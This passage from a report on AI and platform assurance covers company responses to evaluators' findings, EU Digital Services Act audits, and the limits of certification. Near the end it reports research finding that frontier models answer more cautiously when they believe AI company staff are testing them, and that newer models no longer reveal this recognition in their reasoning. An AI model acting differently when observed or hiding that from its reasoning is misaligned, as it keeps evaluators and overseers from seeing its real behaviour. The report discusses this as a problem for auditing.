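| Findings that met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

The evaluators found faults, but Casper and colleagues found no adequate public response to 86% of the significant ones. A response counted as adequate only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments were not much more responsive. The researchers found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

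The 86% can include faults that companies dealt with quietly, so it doesn't measure how many they ignored. A developer may fix a weakness without announcing it, especially if the details would help attackers, or may train the next model differently without crediting anyone. If companies had quietly dealt with half of those 154 faults, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The 14% could also overstate how well companies responded, because an announced safeguard may not work. Neither percentage covers findings that evaluators shared only in private, which companies may have handled better or worse.

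The study is therefore good evidence that the public usually can't tell what companies did, but weak evidence that they did nothing. This is a serious failing in itself, because a buyer who reads about a dangerous fault needs to know whether it is still there. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend similar formal arrangements for AI, covering access, companies' responses, repairs, verification and follow-up.

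### Audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some of these arrangements. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. For each legal obligation, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A platform whose audit is not fully positive has a month to set out in writing how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must later publish both the audit report and this response.

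Much of what the auditors examine is not AI, but they do examine the AI algorithms that choose what people see. The law now also covers chatbots. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The service had declared 159.1 million EU users and must comply by the end of December (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

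Reported compliance with the Digital Services Act improved between the first two rounds of audits, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in the audits looking useful, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports.

| Auditors' conclusions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, all obligations | 72% | 79% |
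| Positive with comments, all obligations | 17% | 15% |
| Negative, all obligations | 11% | 6% |
| Negative, on recommendation algorithms | 13% to 25% | 0% |
| Negative, on manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Negative, on telling people the outcome when they report illegal content | 15% | 43% |

Few conclusions were negative, but 19 of the 23 services still got a negative overall opinion in 2025, because one failed obligation is usually enough. The audits find faults, and platforms have made changes. Most now disclose the main factors behind their recommendations, and several have stopped showing advertisements to minors. However, KPMG found limited evidence that corrections to content moderation last.

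Part of the improvement may come from the auditors. The percentages for all obligations exclude cases in which an auditor reached no conclusion, and those cases include some of the most important. In 2025, auditors reached no conclusion for 18% of services on the duty to assess "systemic" risks, such as threats to elections or public health. Many of these services were under investigation by the Commission.

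The social network X's audit results under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) improved even though it rejected its first auditor's recommendations. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how that auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on systemic risk. X had told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. X then declined to carry out the recommendations, citing the European Commission's open investigation, and hired a different auditor, BDO, which reached no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating. By KPMG's count, X had no negative conclusions on any obligation in 2025.

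BDO was following guidance from a trade body whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, the three firms that did 17 of the first 19 audits. The auditors argue that the Commission may hold significant evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in the Act that lets auditors skip obligations under investigation, and an investigation is a reason to look harder. FTI's work on X shows that an auditor can reach a conclusion despite an open investigation. An auditor worried about unseen evidence could state its conclusion and say what might change it.

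### Whose criteria the platform auditors used

Holznagel mainly criticises the audit criteria. When EY audited Facebook, it copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. EY's contract excluded legal interpretation, but someone has to decide what words in the law such as "timely" and "frequently" mean. If the platform decides, the auditor is checking the platform against the platform's own standards.

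For example, the Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram users had to keep reselecting this option. EY did not mention this as a problem, and it had never set out what an effective choice would require.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on the same few obligations. One of these bans advertising based on profiling to anyone the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted the age that users gave, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 counted as an adult. For YouTube, EY reported that the service sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no method or error rate. EY reached a positive conclusion in both cases. KPMG, auditing TikTok,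 admitted that it could not get enough evidence on every change to the recommendation algorithm during the year, and TikTok got a worse result.

This pattern gives auditors a reason to hide the limits of their work. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of four first-round reports. The confidential annexes may contain the missing figures, but the public has to rely on the public versions too.

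The auditors have a partial defence. The Act sets no benchmarks for many duties, accountants are not judges, and two similar platforms could get opposite results if each firm interpreted the law for itself. Holznagel accepts that risk and compares it to lower courts disagreeing until a higher court settles the question. Having auditors interpret the law seems the better approach, since regulators and critics can challenge an interpretation only if the auditor writes it down.

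It would also help if auditors created simulated users and watched what the algorithm shows them, as Solarova and colleagues recommend. They cite research on TikTok's explanations of why a video appears in someone's feed. For accounts that had never commented on anything, 34% of videos carried the explanation that the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor who read only TikTok's documents might never discover this.

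### Evidence on harm and trust

None of this research measured whether assurance reduced harm to people. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that the platforms' assessments and audits do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. To find out whether assurance reduces harm, researchers would need to compare, for example, the hiring results of similar employers with and without audited tools. A law could make this easier by applying first to a randomly chosen half of employers.

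Evidence from other fields is more encouraging. In the Gujarat experiment, factories polluted less once their auditors had reason to tell the truth. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that California workplaces chosen at random for inspection later had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar workplaces. But officials in both places could punish offenders, so there is little reason to expect the same effect from an audit with no pass mark and hardly any enforcement.

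There is less evidence on trust. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about AI systems with and without a certification label. The label raised people's trust and willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. The respondents were judging imagined situations, so the results do not show what a hospital would pay for a certified tool or whether its patients would accept it. New York's audits are unlikely to increase job seekers' trust if job seekers can't find them. Wright and colleagues also judged that none of the audit reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

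Weak checks are dangerous if a label raises trust regardless of how well the checks were done. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little checking, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal. A voluntary AI certificate with an easy test could also attract untrustworthy companies.

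### False comfort, or a useful record

Critics argue that weak audits are worse than none. Gerchick and colleagues give examples from New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

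The harm from this depends on what people stop doing because of it. Suppose the retail chain's recruiters reread 500 rejected applications a month and catch 20 mistakes. If the chain stops the rereading because of a clean audit, 20 more people a month lose a fair chance, even if everything in the audit is true. If the recruiters never reread any applications, a weak audit costs the chain money but leaves applicants no worse off.

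*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. If outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, a company can release anything outsiders haven't had time to test. This is a good objection to rules under which missing evidence counts in the company's favour, as it did when X's negative conclusions disappeared. It is weaker against assurance in general, because a law or contract can treat "no conclusion" as a failure. But a sound product may then have to wait because an assurer is slow or short of staff.

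Defenders reply that even a poor audit leaves a record and sets a deadline. X, for example, had to put its refusal in writing. Holznagel, though critical, learned from EY's report that Facebook allows itself 72 hours to act "without undue delay" on certain complaints, and that it treats a user as breaking the rules "frequently" only after seven violations in a year. Regulators can now dispute those numbers. In New York, the comptroller could find 17 potential problems only because employers had to publish their audits.

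Pornhub again refused this year to check the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Although Pornhub can no longer claim to be unaware of the problem, the audit has not changed its policy.

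A record helps only if somebody with power uses it. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, but it had been investigating those breaches since 2023, before FTI's first report. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under New York's law when they wrote. The case for imperfect audits is therefore fairly strong where a regulator reads the reports and can demand changes, but weaker than the critics' case where nobody does, as in the first two years of New York's law.

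### Whether assurers can keep up

Even the platform audits, which examine fairly mature services, come out late. The first round covered August 2023 to June 2024, but the reports appeared in the last quarter of 2024, when the platforms had already been changing their algorithms for months since the audited period. Frontier models change faster, and each new one may have abilities that nobody has written a test for.

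Assessors face other difficulties besides speed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. It is also hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. Adding staff would not by itself resolve these problems.

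Some models also change their answers depending on who they think is testing them. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the research group Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but the behaviour has become harder to detect because newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older models sometimes did.

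Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that such sampling does not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors do need this sampling to find known faults, but Steinhardt is right that it does not anticipate new ones.

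Chiodo also argued that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every assurer today. The requirement is too strict for narrow claims, though more reasonable for a claim that a whole model is safe. A small team can check, for example, whether a company's monitoring covers all of its agents, and then recheck this automatically after each release.

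Assurers could keep up more easily if developers slowed down, as Amodei urged the industry to do in September. But he also wants outside evaluators to confirm the slowdown, which would add to the work of the same small group of people.
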